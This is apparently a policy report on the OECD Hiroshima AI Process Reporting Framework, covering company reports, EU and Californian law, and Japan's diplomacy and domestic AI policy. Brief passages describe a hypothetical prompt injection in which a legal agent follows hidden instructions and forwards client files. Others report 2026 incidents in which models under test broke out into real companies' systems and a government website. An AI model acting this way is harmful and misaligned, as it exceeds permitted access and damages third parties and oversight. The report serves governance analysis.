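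If that is right, four of the 31 reports came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and a fifth came from Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. A report from Mistral AI would have been valuable because the company trains large models in France, where the other participants mostly use or adapt them.

The absence of two Japanese companies, Preferred Networks and SoftBank, is also a loss. Preferred Networks trains its own models, so questions 1 and 1A would have been more relevant to it than to most Japanese participants. SoftBank's first report was unusually concrete about how it sorts projects by risk. Neither has publicly said it has withdrawn, and both could still report before the January deadline.

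They are late under the OECD's earlier rules, which require organisations to report at least every 12 months. The deadline for SoftBank and Preferred Networks was in April 2026, before version 2.0 existed, and Amazon's was 31 October. All three companies' old reports were still on the OECD's list in November. In its announcements about version 2.0, the OECD only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually, which suggests that it doesn't want to enforce the rule while it is trying to attract new participants. A customer who finds SoftBank on the list has to check the date to learn that the company's report is more than a year and a half old.

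### What the first reports contain on AI agents

Question 14 begins, "Do you develop or deploy agentic AI systems". Organisations that answer yes then select the controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, and records of what the agent did. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", a welcome option because it lets a company admit a gap without having to write about it.

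The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a staff article of 1 December 2026, gives the first results from the 31 reports published in October. Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Some have only a few internal research agents, while others have put agent features into thousands of product releases. The agents' uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

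Of those 26 organisations, 20 reported specific ways of identifying risks from agents' abilities, and 16 described how agents fit into their wider risk management. Eight also assessed the whole system around the agent, including its tools, the data and memory it can access, the other systems it connects to and the setting where people use it.

Assessing a model together with the tools and data it can access, which only eight described, is the practice most likely to catch serious problems. Suppose a law firm gives an agent access to its email and its clients' files. The model may have passed every test its developer ran, because in those tests it could only produce text. But if someone sends the firm a document with hidden instructions, the agent might follow them and forward confidential files to a stranger. An assessment that included the mailbox and the files could find this problem, which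 an assessment of the model alone would miss. This work doesn't require a large staff, since according to the same article, one company with fewer than ten employees checks which tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

These figures are the clearest benefit of the new format so far. Readers can now work out that six of the 26 organisations with agents reported no specific way of identifying the risks.

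The OECD counts an organisation that builds agents for millions of customers the same as one that has bought a few for its own office, though the second may reasonably do less. An organisation can also use a practice without describing it, so eight is a minimum. Version 1 had no question about agents, so the figures don't show whether companies are managing agents better than a year earlier. The next round should allow that comparison if the OECD keeps the questions the same.

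Most of what these organisations describe is also only loosely related to frontier risk. An agent that leaks a client's files causes serious but familiar harm. The same controls would matter in more dangerous cases, such as a highly capable agent breaking into other companies' networks, but the published totals do not separate developers of highly capable models from firms that use agents to answer customers.

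### The same companies a year later

Several developers changed their policies on severe risks between the two rounds, so copying their 2025 answers into the new form would have given an outdated picture. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Hitachi reported in both years, and their cases show what a full answer to the new questions would have to add.

In its 2025 report, OpenAI did not explain what a model at its "Critical" capability level could do. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

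OpenAI's second report covers the third quarter of 2026 and appeared a month after that announcement. Astra is the kind of example that belongs in the answer to question 1A, so that answer is a good place to judge how seriously the company took the exercise. OpenAI had already published the news about Astra on its website, so people who follow AI security did not need the report to learn about it. An annual questionnaire is too slow for warnings of this kind, but it can still be useful afterwards if the company sets out in one place what it found, which safeguards it added and who approved the next step.

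OpenAI's policies have also become harder to summarise because it now has two documents. It based its 2025 answer on the Preparedness Framework, and has since added the *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that the EU's AI Act covers. According to the newer document, the two together describe OpenAI's practices but may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the newer one depends on legal limits for computing power. Readers of any OpenAI answer about "unreasonable" risk therefore need to know which definition it is using.

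Microsoft's first report covered the three dangerous capabilities in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), dated February, adds thresholds for two more, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A complete answer in the 2026 report would therefore cover all five. The G7 never named loss of control in the Hiroshima code, so Microsoft's policy is now more explicit about that frontier risk than the international text the company reports on.

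In its first report, Anthropic (2025) mostly referred readers to its website, which has since changed. On its *Voluntary Commitments* page, which the 2025 report relied on, the company now describes a compliance framework from December 2025 and a February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

These changes may be significant. Anthropic says it revised the scaling policy to reflect its current understanding of AI and of how to reduce catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute calls version 3.0 of the policy a "walk-back on pause commitments" and wants Anthropic to reverse it. Either way, a person comparing the company's reports should be able to see that the commitment changed, but the 2025 report does not contain the earlier wording. In question 1A, the OECD asks for a description in the form itself, which should discourage companies from giving only a link but does not prevent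 it.

Hitachi is a different sort of company, and the first round's questions on risk suited it badly. In its 2025 answer, Hitachi said its ethical principles set standards of conduct for three phases of a project (planning, putting the system into use, and maintaining it) and seven matters to consider in every phase. A reader can learn from this when Hitachi's staff think about risk, but not how much risk would be too much.

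Under version 2.0, Hitachi could give much the same answer again, since the OECD accepts a description of processes from any organisation that has no formal thresholds. It could give a better answer by setting a threshold, even though it is not a frontier developer. Hitachi supplies equipment for railways and power grids, where engineers already measure the severity of failures. It might say, for example, that it will not let an AI system control part of a grid if a single error could cut off more than a certain number of homes for more than an hour. Customers and regulators could then hold the company to that threshold.

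## Whether reporting changes what companies do

Filling in the questionnaire seems to have helped some companies organise their work on AI risk. There is very little evidence that it led any of them to test a model more thoroughly, add a safeguard or delay a release. Most of what is known comes from companies that chose to report. Laws in the EU and California now require the largest developers to do some of what the G7 code only recommends. In 2026, AI models entered real companies' systems during tests, which exposed gaps in the laws and larger gaps in the Reporting Framework.

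### Four ways a report could reduce risk

The reports could make AI safer even though the OECD does not verify them. Suppose a company sells software that uses AI to sort insurance claims. While answering the OECD's questions about incidents, its staff might notice that nobody is responsible for complaints about the software and assign someone. They might read in a competitor's report how it tests a similar product and copy the method. An insurer might compare the two companies' reports and buy from the one with better tests. A regulator might read both and learn which tests are practical enough to require by law.

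Reporting could change what companies do through their staff, competitors, customers or regulators, and each route depends on a different condition. Staff have to look at what the company does rather than paste in its policies. Competitors have to give enough detail for others to copy. Customers have to know that the reports exist and be able to compare them, and regulators have to find them reliable enough to use. Bogen and colleagues found that the first round left it unclear how reporting would lead to better practice, and recommended spelling this out.

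### Internal review

The strongest evidence is for changes inside the companies that report. In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed people from seven Japanese companies and from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Many said that preparing the report had made departments coordinate and think about their own practices. Several participants also told the OECD that the exercise had unexpectedly clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications now cites such benefits on its page about the framework.

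The claim that the form got departments talking is believable, partly because several Japanese companies also complained about how hard the coordination was. But better communication does not necessarily lower risk, since a legal team may learn what the engineers test for without the engineers testing for anything new. Neither the interview study nor the OECD's summaries of participants' comments give an example of a safeguard that a company added because of the form.

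The people giving these accounts also had reason to be positive, because most had written their company's report themselves. The researchers promised them anonymity, which should have encouraged honesty, but some sessions included several companies at once. Eight of the first 19 participants, including Anthropic, did not give an interview, and the researchers did not interview companies that had decided against reporting.

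Bogen and colleagues consulted more widely, receiving 110 responses to a survey of researchers, public interest groups, policymakers, developers and deployers, and also conducting interviews. They disclosed that Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund Brookings, and that one of the team has since joined Amazon Web Services. They criticised large developers' reports as vague, so those ties do not seem to have softened their conclusions about them.

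In their survey, Bogen and colleagues asked participants whether completing the form had encouraged changes to their organisation's policies, the most relevant question anyone has put to them. Respondents could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" and then elaborate. Bogen and colleagues printed the question in an appendix but did not publish a count of the answers. Only 24 organisations had reported by then, so the numbers would have been small, but even two or three examples of changed policies would have been useful.

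Companies may not spend long enough on the form to learn much from completing it. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still estimated that this would take three to four hours.

Even a visible improvement might have a cause other than the framework. If NTT has since opened its planned help desks, for example, the reporting form may not be the reason, because the company already had the plan when it answered. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies explain how their governance has changed over time, and whether the framework or something else caused the change. The answers would still be unverified, but they would address whether reporting changes what companies do.

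### Learning from other companies

Some companies read each other's reports. Several of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had noticed how much the level of detail varied, and some wanted a word or page limit because long reports were hard to read. The Brookings survey also included a question on whether other organisations' reports were useful for internal policies, but again the published study doesn't give a count of the answers.

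The reports are probably most useful to small companies with ordinary problems. A firm that has never classified its AI projects by risk, for example, could quickly adapt SoftBank's criteria. Bogen and colleagues had recommended filters for the type and size of organisation, but the OECD lets readers search by keyword, country and reporting period. A small deployer may therefore have to open many reports to find one from a similar firm.

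Frontier developers have less to learn from the reports. They need to know which tests reveal a dangerous ability and how often a safeguard fails, but companies rarely included such results in 2025. Publishing some of these results would be unwise, since a detailed account of a failed safeguard could help an attacker. The OECD noted in its early analysis that several participants already work with competitors through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. Such private exchanges are better suited to sensitive findings than an annual public form.

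### Customers and investors

Customers can't use the reports to put pressure on companies if they don't know the reports exist. About half of the respondents to the Brookings survey were familiar with the framework but did not know it in detail. The survey probably overstates awareness among ordinary business customers, because respondents came from LinkedIn, specialist mailing lists and Slack channels, where interest in AI governance is likely to be high. Researchers were also the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation. Bogen and colleagues also concluded that deployers, who buy AI from developers and would have the most use for the reports, remain largely unfamiliar with them.

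Some companies write their reports with customers in mind. Those that sell to other businesses told Ema and colleagues that a detailed report could help clients decide what to buy. Salesforce's Paula Goldman makes the commercial argument in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. One interviewee thought recognition from shareholders and institutional investors could become a strong driving force, which implies it was not one yet. Neither the Tokyo nor the Brookings study describes a customer who chose or dropped a supplier because of a report.

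Most members of the OECD's task force had still not reported by late 2025, which is also discouraging because they are among the companies that know the framework best. More of them presumably would have reported if they had expected it to win customers. Most of the developers and deployers in the Partners' Community, a group of companies and other organisations that help promote the process, did report, but they had already agreed to support it.

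Comparing the reports is also difficult. On 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented draft criteria and a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo. Most of their interviewees attended, as did Japanese officials, and some participants strongly objected. The researchers came to share much of the concern, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

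That is a good argument against a single league table, because ranking OpenAI against a Romanian consultancy would mean little. But it still makes sense to compare similar companies on specific facts, such as whether each frontier developer says what result would stop a release. The researchers leave some room for such comparisons. In slides for an OECD workshop that month, the Ema Lab, University of Tokyo (2025) advised auditors, rating agencies and journalists against comparative judgments that ignore differences between companies' business models. Companies may also resist comparison because, as Bogen and colleagues note, it could expose gaps in their practices.

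Governments could create the missing pressure. Bogen and colleagues suggest that those in the Friends Group should count a meaningful report in a company's favor when they award contracts or funding. A company that wanted to sell AI to a health ministry would then have a financial reason to write a good report, but also a stronger reason to exaggerate.

### Material for regulators

The OECD has made the clearest official use of the first reports so far. It analysed them and drew on participants' feedback when it rewrote the form. Bogen and colleagues found that developers would benefit from knowing whether and how policymakers use their answers. Some companies write their reports mainly for regulators, hoping to shape future rules, so a government that relied on the reports would be relying partly on lobbying.

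Regulators could use the companies' reports to decide what to ask developers. If a company says publicly that outside experts test every model, an official with legal powers can ask for the experts' findings. Japan's 2025 AI law gives its government some authority to investigate, and the EU can demand documents from developers.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act binds anyone who provides general-purpose AI models in the EU, with extra rules for the most powerful ones. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but is still bound by the Act. By contrast, its failure to report to the OECD has had no consequences. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on the largest developers.

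| | Reporting Framework, version 2.0 | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty on severe risk | Describe thresholds or processes | Assess and reduce the risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who reads the details | The public | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | The public, except for incident reports |
| Incidents | Describe how the organisation handles them | Report serious ones to the AI Office | Report critical ones to the state |
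| Heaviest penalty | Removal from the OECD's list | A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A fine of $1 million per violation |

The difference is clearest in the rules on who is responsible for risk. The OECD asks a company who has the authority to release a model, and the company can describe whatever arrangement it has. Under the EU code, a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the provider must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company with one overworked safety manager could answer the OECD honestly without meeting the EU code's requirements.

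Legal deadlines also seem to prompt disclosure. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for models that the AI Act covers. At the end of July, days before enforcement of the Act's rules for these models was due to begin, it explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the EU code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Anthropic published a risk report in August. A reader who wants to know how these companies judge the dangers of their models would start with those documents, and there is no sign that either company wrote them because of the OECD.

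The OECD reports still save readers time, because they follow a common set of questions, while companies' own policies are organised differently. They also cover ordinary subjects, such as privacy and watermarks, that a document on catastrophic risk may leave out. They include companies such as RATP, which are not frontier developers and might otherwise publish very little about how they manage AI. For frontier risk, saving readers time is useful but gives developers little reason to behave differently.

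### The case for having both

Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter take a more favourable view in *Bridging frameworks*, published on the OECD's website, where they argue that the Reporting Framework complements EU law. They write as members of civil society, and the OECD does not necessarily share their opinions. They cite a June 2026 study by the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), which compared version 2.0 of the framework with the AI Act and the code of practice. It found that EU rules also cover the subjects of 80% of the OECD's questions, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the EU requirements.

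Multiplying those figures shows that about 46% of the whole questionnaire has at least partial alignment. A company that sells in Europe can therefore save work by reusing evidence it has already gathered for the EU. Ségerie and Salter add that the OECD report is public, so a company can show its practices to a wider audience and compare them with those of its peers.

Their case is convincing on cost and visibility but weaker on whether reporting changes conduct, because in their example the company does the difficult work to comply with the law and then describes that work to the OECD. A company also cannot use the report as a substitute for compliance, since the OECD states that taking part is not equivalent to meeting the requirements of any other framework.

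Laws in California and the EU could still make the reports more trustworthy. California bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, and the ban seems to cover statements in a company's OECD report. The EU's AI Office could also compare a company's public answers with the confidential documents it holds. Either would give companies a reason, absent from the OECD's own rules, to be careful about what they report.

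### The 2026 incidents as a test

In the summer of 2026 several developers admitted that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September, and assessed its models' behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta confirmed a case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google made a similar admission in September, according to the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI's agents also breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

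Nothing in the first round of reports suggested such a problem. The OECD's early analysis of 19 reports, including those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, described secure testing environments as standard. The companies may have described their practices honestly. The models they tested in 2026 were far more capable than earlier ones, and one failure doesn't prove that a company's arrangements are generally poor. But no outsider had checked the companies' descriptions, and a reader who relied on them would have been too confident.

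The framework did not require the companies to report the incidents. The OECD asks organisations for their policies and practices on incident reporting, so a company can explain how it would handle an intrusion without mentioning one that has happened. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it did not make a serious incident a reason to update a report early, although it could have used its power to request an extra submission.

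Meta has never filed a report, so it had nothing to update. Anthropic, OpenAI and probably Google submitted their 2026 reports between June and September, and they could choose whether to include incidents. A report from June could not have covered Anthropic's disclosures, which began on 30 July. By 19 November, no organisation had filed a second report on the new form to update its first.

According to GovAI, the public instead learned of the incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies' own announcements, companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) complain that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such events.

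Binding law did only somewhat better. The EU's rules led OpenAI to notify public authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but they do not require an independent outside investigation. Californian officials said the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Most of the categories in SB 53 involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, so an AI agent can break into a company without triggering the duty to report. The value of a legal reporting duty therefore depends on how the law defines an incident.

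Governments have since looked for faster reporting channels. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US State Department website. A new White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Later that month Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries start a pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026).

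An annual questionnaire can't warn of incidents as they happen, and the OECD runs a separate monitor of AI incidents. But when a model escapes from a test, the company's published account of how it tests models may no longer be accurate. In January 2026, months before the first disclosures, Bogen and colleagues proposed that companies update their reports after a major incident or a significant jump in capability, as well as on a fixed schedule. A dated paragraph on what failed and what the company changed would be enough, and it would take less time than the original form.

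## How Japan has promoted the process since 2023

Japan's G7 presidency ended in December 2023, and the government has since concentrated on recruiting supporters for the Hiroshima AI Process. The Friends Group grew from 49 countries and regions in May 2024 to 66 in March 2026, and Japan twice hosted its members in Tokyo, apparently at little cost. The G7 kept endorsing the process after Donald Trump returned to the White House, though mostly as a way to build trust in AI and speed up its use. Japanese leaders promoted it in much the same terms and said little about frontier risk until late 2026.

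### Recruiting governments and companies

Many of the Friends Group's first 49 members already belonged to the OECD. At the launch on 2 May 2024, Kishida asked them to work with Japan to put the guiding principles and the code into practice. Governments join voluntarily and need only support "the spirit" of the process, so members do not have to pass laws or persuade any companies to report.

Kishida left office that October. His successor, Shigeru Ishiba, sent a video message to the Friends Group's first in-person meeting, held at the Hotel New Otani in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. Attendees heard from Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who had praised the speed of the original talks, and visited the electronics company NEC. According to MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, a state minister hoped that a shared understanding of the problems would promote international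 rule-making.

On the second day Japan announced the Partners' Community, with 16 founding organisations. According to CAIDP, one of the newcomers, ten more joined on 29 October 2025, including Anthropic, Adobe, the World Economic Forum and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). By the following March the community had 38 partners. They now include several developers of frontier AI, the World Bank, Japan's aid agency and a few non-profits.

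This is real diplomatic growth, but it has not produced a similar spread of company reports. Organisations from only nine countries reported in 2026.

### New Delhi and Tokyo in early 2026

On 17 February 2026, Japan's MIC held a 55-minute session on the process in New Delhi, during India's AI Impact Summit, with the OECD, Microsoft and the Indian company Infosys. The session was about how to align national policies with shared expectations for transparency, safety and accountability, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page.

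Two days later Takaichi, who had become prime minister in October 2025, addressed the summit by video. She called "trustworthiness" the key to AI innovation and promised to expand the Friends Group, including among developing countries, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). She also announced that the group would meet in Tokyo the next month. Jiji Press's *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026) described the meeting as a conference on the "utilization" of AI.

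The meeting took place on 15 and 16 March, again at the New Otani, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) reports 190 participants. Thirty-four of the 66 members attended, including Japan, and nine sent someone of ministerial rank: Japan, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Peru, Finland and Switzerland. Japan was the only G7 country to do so. Japan evidently has an audience in South-East Asia, but the governments with the most influence over frontier developers did not treat the meeting as a priority.

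At the event, the OECD opened its pilot of the revised questionnaire, which became version 2.0. The World Bank announced an AI Academy to train people from developing countries. Eight organisations, including Google, Microsoft and NEC, had exhibitions.

### The Action Plan

At the close of the meeting the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced its *Action Plan 2026*, a list of voluntary projects for the coming year. The projects fall under five headings:

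- workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the Reporting Framework
- training and information on AI governance
- a study of how the process fits with other rules
- shared knowledge about using AI
- courses that build AI skills

MIC helps to lead work under all five.

An annex describes contributions from 20 public bodies, companies and other organisations. The table sorts the contributions by main purpose, which takes some judgement because several companies offered both governance advice and training.

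| Main purpose | Number | Contributors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | 1 | SaferAI | A workshop on modelling large-scale risks to society from frontier AI |
| AI governance and compatible rules | 12 | Public bodies in Singapore and Thailand, Adobe, Anthropic, Autodesk, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NTT, Salesforce | NTT shares lessons from governing AI across nearly 1,000 group companies |
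| Capacity building | 5 | Asian Productivity Organization, CAIDP, ISACA (a professional association), Japan's aid agency, a network of AI research centres | The aid agency expands an online AI course for developing countries |
| Adoption of AI | 2 | Business Software Alliance, UNDP | UNDP helps 14 governments obtain computing power and technical training |

SaferAI, the non-profit that also advised the OECD on version 1, planned its workshop for the first half of 2026. It is the only contributor to use the word "frontier". Anthropic comes next closest by mentioning its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it was already publishing that policy. Singapore offered a session on the risks of AI agents. Japan coordinates the plan but is not named as a leader of any project specifically about severe risks. MIC's one-page Japanese summary lists SaferAI among organisations sharing information about governance,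 with no mention of frontier AI.

In the plan's defense, Cambodia and Peru arguably have more use for trained officials than for a discussion of how to test models they do not build. This also makes the size of the Friends Group poor evidence of concern about frontier risk, since its members mostly have other needs.

Many of the entries are not new projects. Autodesk, an American design software company, lists more than 40 transparency cards it has already published. UNDP lists its aim of raising $10 billion to unlock 40 million jobs by 2035, which it would presumably pursue without the Friends Group. The firmest commitments are modest ones with dates, such as Adobe's seminar on marking the origin of digital content, due in the second half of 2026, and a working paper from Fayston, the South Korean school.

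### What Japan spends

The closest published figure for the cost is in the government's AI budget request for the 2026 fiscal year, which began in April. The Cabinet Office's summary of the request includes Friends Group meetings and research on international AI governance in a line of 300 million yen (around $2 million). That line also covers other work, so the request for these activities is at most 300 million yen. Ministries requested 188.9 billion yen for AI in total, plus some items they had not yet costed. MIC's work against disinformation falls within a separate line of 1.5 billion yen.

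The final AI budget was much larger, at 502.7 billion yen. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* assigns 1.1 billion of that, or about 0.2%, to leadership in AI governance, and 387.3 billion to a programme for building AI models for robots and other machines. The Friends Group has no entry of its own and may not be included in the 1.1 billion, because the totals leave out programmes whose AI spending the government could not separate from their other spending.

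Neither document shows a payment to the OECD for the Reporting Framework or the number of staff working on the process, and neither covers the March 2026 meeting, which fell in the previous fiscal year. The full cost is therefore higher than any figure here, although it would have to be many times higher to be a significant part of Japan's AI spending.

These sums fit the view of the process as inexpensive diplomacy. A government worried about frontier AI risk might also spend little on it, since the OECD runs the questionnaire and international meetings don't need costly facilities. But the budget line funds meetings and governance research, which would serve a country seeking prestige or compatible rules at least as well as one worried about engineered pathogens.

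### The G7 under Canada

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term. At the Kananaskis summit in June, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" with 47 commitments. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group considers the statement a deliberate shift away from the emphasis on risk at the 2018 Charlevoix summit, where 21 of 24 AI commitments concerned risks. The group describes Trump as "fully on board" at both summits.

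The G7 leaders kept the Hiroshima AI Process after this change of emphasis and used it to support the new goal. In a roadmap for AI adoption, they planned to "leverage the outcomes" of the process "to foster trust", according to CAIDP. Their statement also listed the Friends Group among initiatives to help developing countries gain access to AI.

G7 digital ministers gave the Reporting Framework polite but lukewarm support when they met in Montréal in December 2025. The UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) page lists "AI for growth" as the first theme. The ministers recognised the framework's role in "facilitating user trust" and noted "the interest in its continued uptake". They credited it to Italy's presidency and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

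### The G7 under France

The G7 digital ministers (2026) endorsed the process more warmly in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework. They commended the new version and called it "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk more consistent. They also welcomed the Friends Group, its new members from developing countries and the Action Plan.

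In the same paragraph, the ministers said that malicious actors might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. A G7 text was therefore once again covering severe risks alongside the Hiroshima AI Process. However, the ministers did not mention loss of control, and they promised a "pro-innovation approach".

The United States took part, so the Trump administration accepted a text that praised the process and named these dangers. It gave up very little, because the framework is voluntary and most of the American companies that submit reports already supported it. The administration prefers to talk about security and innovation, so it may also have found the wording easier to accept than Japan's usual formula. Japanese officials nearly always speak of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but the ministers wrote "secure, responsible and trustworthy",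 and the section on AI security does not use the words "safe" or "safety". No public account explains who asked for the change.

Two weeks later the US government, acting alone, used compulsory powers to order Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds. Bitter (2026) recounts in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice.

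The order came days before the leaders met at Evian, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them to discuss access to frontier models and threats to national security. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) responds to the rapid progress of frontier AI by assigning work to finance ministers, central banks and a group of cyber experts, and does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process. Finance ministers are a natural choice in a text about growth, so the omission isn't a rejection of the process. But it does suggest that the leaders did not see the process as their first resort for an urgent problem with frontier models.

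### What Japan asked for

Takaichi and President Emmanuel Macron had agreed at a meeting on 1 April to promote international governance in line with the process and to work together more closely in the G7, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). They also stressed the need for deeper cooperation on safety and security risks from AI models. Japan therefore probably encouraged the favourable wording in Paris, though the agreement doesn't show who drafted the passage or proposed the reference to weapons.

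Noriko Horiuchi, a state minister at MIC, represented Japan at the Paris meeting. Speaking about secure AI, she said she wanted the Friends Group to include more developing countries and the new questionnaire to attract more small and medium-sized firms, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The document does not record her asking for compulsory capability thresholds or more detail about dangerous capabilities.

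She may have raised those subjects in private, and a ministry's press release is selective, but it does show which of her requests the ministry wanted to publicize. The headline request was about small firms. That makes sense for a government that wants more participants, or wider use of AI under a common set of rules, but one chiefly concerned with frontier risk would have had little reason to lead with it.

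MIC also gave Japan slightly more credit than the ministers had. In its summary, MIC called the Hiroshima AI Process as a whole an "important multi-stakeholder platform", but in their declaration, the ministers applied that phrase to the revised Reporting Framework.

### From the "dark side" to "trustworthy AI"

Japan's speeches about the process never gave severe risk much prominence, so talk of trust and adoption did not displace it. The G7 did not add the risks of biological weapons and self-copying models until the code of conduct of October 2023, and Kishida did not mention them when he launched the Friends Group six months later.

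Talk of risk in general did recede. Kishida's launch speech and Takaichi's (2026) message to the group, in *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, are of similar length, and both have official English translations. Kishida used "risk" or "risks" six times and "trustworthy" twice, while Takaichi used "risks" once and "trustworthy" five times. Kishida justified international governance mainly as a way to confront AI's "dark side". Takaichi began by describing AI as a cornerstone of Japan's growth strategy and presented trustworthy AI as a condition for innovation. The only risks she specified concerned information security.

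Word counts from two speeches are weak evidence, since a different speechwriter could account for some of the change. But the shift matches the one in the G7's texts and Japan's commercial plans. MIC's *総務省重点施策2027*, the ministry's list of priorities for 2027, puts the overseas expansion of Japanese AI under the heading of winning global markets.

The language changed again later in 2026, after the release of models that could find and exploit software flaws. By October and November, Fujii and Takaichi were both talking about frontier AI, and Takaichi named loss of control. Fujii tied his remarks to the Hiroshima AI Process, but Jiji's brief report on Takaichi's remarks, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, does not mention the process. Japan's concern about severe risks seems to have grown with the models' abilities, and the government has only partly connected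 that concern to the process, which it had been promoting for three years.

### Conviction or routine

Support for the process under Kishida, Ishiba and Takaichi is less impressive than it looks because each of them had little to decide. All three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party, so none came to power with a partisan reason to drop a predecessor's initiative. MIC organised both Tokyo meetings, which took place a little over a year apart in the same hotel, and Matsuo spoke at each. Ending a programme takes a ministry more effort than continuing it once the programme has a website, a budget line and an annual event.

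Takaichi seems to have a personal interest in the process. In her March message she traced Japan's role to 2016, when she was communications minister and proposed that the G7 discuss principles for AI development. She also promoted the Friends Group in New Delhi and discussed the process with Macron, which is more than a prime minister has to do to maintain an inherited programme. She seems convinced that Japan should help write the international rules for AI. Her actions are much weaker evidence that she is concerned about frontier risk, because her 2016 proposal, as she described it, was about AI's effects on society and the economy.

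Japan's continued support for the process would be stronger evidence of commitment if it had persisted despite opposition. The United States was the most likely opponent, but the Trump administration accepted texts supporting the process in both 2025 and 2026. Japan did not have to choose between the process and its main ally, partly because it had asked for nothing that would burden American developers.

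The AI summit Takaichi wants to host would be harder to treat as routine because Japan would set the agenda. It would have to decide whether to use its influence to press frontier developers about their most dangerous models or to recruit more countries to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group.

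## What Japan does about frontier risk at home

Japan did little about frontier risk at home until 2026. Its AI law of 2025 has no penalties, its safety institute could not evaluate frontier models by itself, and its official guidelines only suggest that companies might use the OECD's Reporting Framework. After models with strong cyber abilities appeared, the government rewrote its AI plan and began to revise the law. By the end of November 2026 it had settled on an outline that would require developers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report serious incidents to the Japanese government. The Hiroshima AI Process, however, played little visible part in the change.

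### A law to promote AI

Parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. On its page about the law, the Cabinet Office gives two reasons for it: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about the risks. The law deals mostly with the first problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls it an "innovation-first" blueprint.

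Articles 1 and 3 of the Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) set out the law's aims, which are to use AI to improve people's lives and the economy, keep the ability to develop the technology in Japan, and make the country's AI industry more competitive. A single paragraph covers the risks, with crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples. The law also describes AI as important for national security, but it does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

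Under Article 7, companies should "endeavor" to use AI actively in their business and "must cooperate" with the government's measures. The law doesn't define cooperation or penalize companies for refusing it. If a developer declined to tell officials whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, officials could not fine it or order it to hand over its test results.

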